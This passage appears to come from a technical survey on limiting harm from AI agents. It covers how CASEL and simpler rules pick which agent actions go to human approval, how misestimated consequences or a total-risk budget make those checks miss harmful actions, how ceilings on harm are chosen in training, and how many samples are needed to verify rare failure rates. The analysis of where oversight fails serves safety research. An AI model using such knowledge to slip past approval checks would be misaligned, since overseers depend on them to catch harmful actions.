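| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Taking consequence into account roughly halved the share of harmful tasks. But multiplying the two estimates and checking the actions with the highest scores worked about as well as CASEL's fuller calculation, which mainly reduced the number of actions people had to approve. The main comparison did not include clarifying questions, and no experiment used abstention. Each check's effectiveness was assumed, so the results compare the selection rules only within the simulation and don't show how much harm they would prevent in use.

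When the researchers halved every consequence estimate, CASEL's share of harmful tasks rose from 7.02% to 18.8%. No halved estimate can reach the cut-off of 0.55, so presumably the program could no longer request approval. That would also explain why the share rose to 25.9% for the method that ranks actions only by their probability of failure.

The team also tried limiting the total estimated risk an agent may take over a task. With the same amount of computation, this raised the share of harmful tasks to 11.82%. Once an agent reached the limit, the program used its checks on later, low-risk actions. A sensible limit on total harm can therefore lead the program to intervene in poorly chosen places.

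### Choosing and verifying a ceiling

With ceilings, a company doesn't have to decide how many rude answers are as bad as one deleted database. If its agent makes 100,000 tool calls a year and the company could survive one deletion a year, the ceiling is 1 in 100,000 calls. The company still has to judge how severe a deletion is in order to know how many it could survive.

In practice, researchers often choose ceilings by trial and error, just as they choose weights. Dai and colleagues set their cost limit to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method for changing a model's behaviour while preserving its safety. The method's multipliers adapt automatically, but the researchers still chose a main tolerance by experiment, taking the smallest value that restored safety almost to its original level and kept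 the intended change in behaviour.

Ceilings also imply ratios between harms, although the developer doesn't choose them directly. If the multipliers settle at 20 for rude answers and 200 for deletions, training weights one deletion as heavily as ten rude answers. A developer who finds that ratio absurd should change the ceilings. A harm below its ceiling has a multiplier of zero, so training doesn't push it any lower, even when doing so would barely reduce performance on the task.

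A very low ceiling on harm is as hard to enforce as a penalty on a rare output. If 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, one of Han's runs, with 2,560 answers, would have only a 23% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Even the corrected scorer's averages were off by about 1 percentage point. That error matters little for a ceiling of 10%, but it is 100 times as large as a ceiling of 0.01%.

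Verifying the finished model takes still more samples. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below ε, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

| Ceiling | Samples needed if none fails | Samples needed if one fails |
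|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 470,000 |

The company that can tolerate one deletion a year would need to test as many calls as the agent makes in three years, without a single failure. A model whose failure rate is only slightly below the ceiling will also usually fail the test. Even if the true rate is half of a 1 in 10,000 ceiling, the chance of getting through 29,956 samples without a failure is only 22%.

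These numbers are for one kind of harm. With 20 prompts per category, as in the test of *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a model could pass every prompt in a category and still have a failure rate of almost 14%. The samples must also resemble the situations the model will face in use, and each new version of the model needs a new test.

Limits on average harm, rather than on a failure rate, have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used 40,000 simulated records to certify a limit on the average harm of the actions their program ran without a check. They could not certify any limit below 0.014, although the true average was about 0.0035. With four times as many records, the lowest limit they could reliably certify fell only to 0.009.

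An engineer can directly check a limit outside the model, such as an access token without permission to delete volumes, so this kind of limit doesn't require such sampling.
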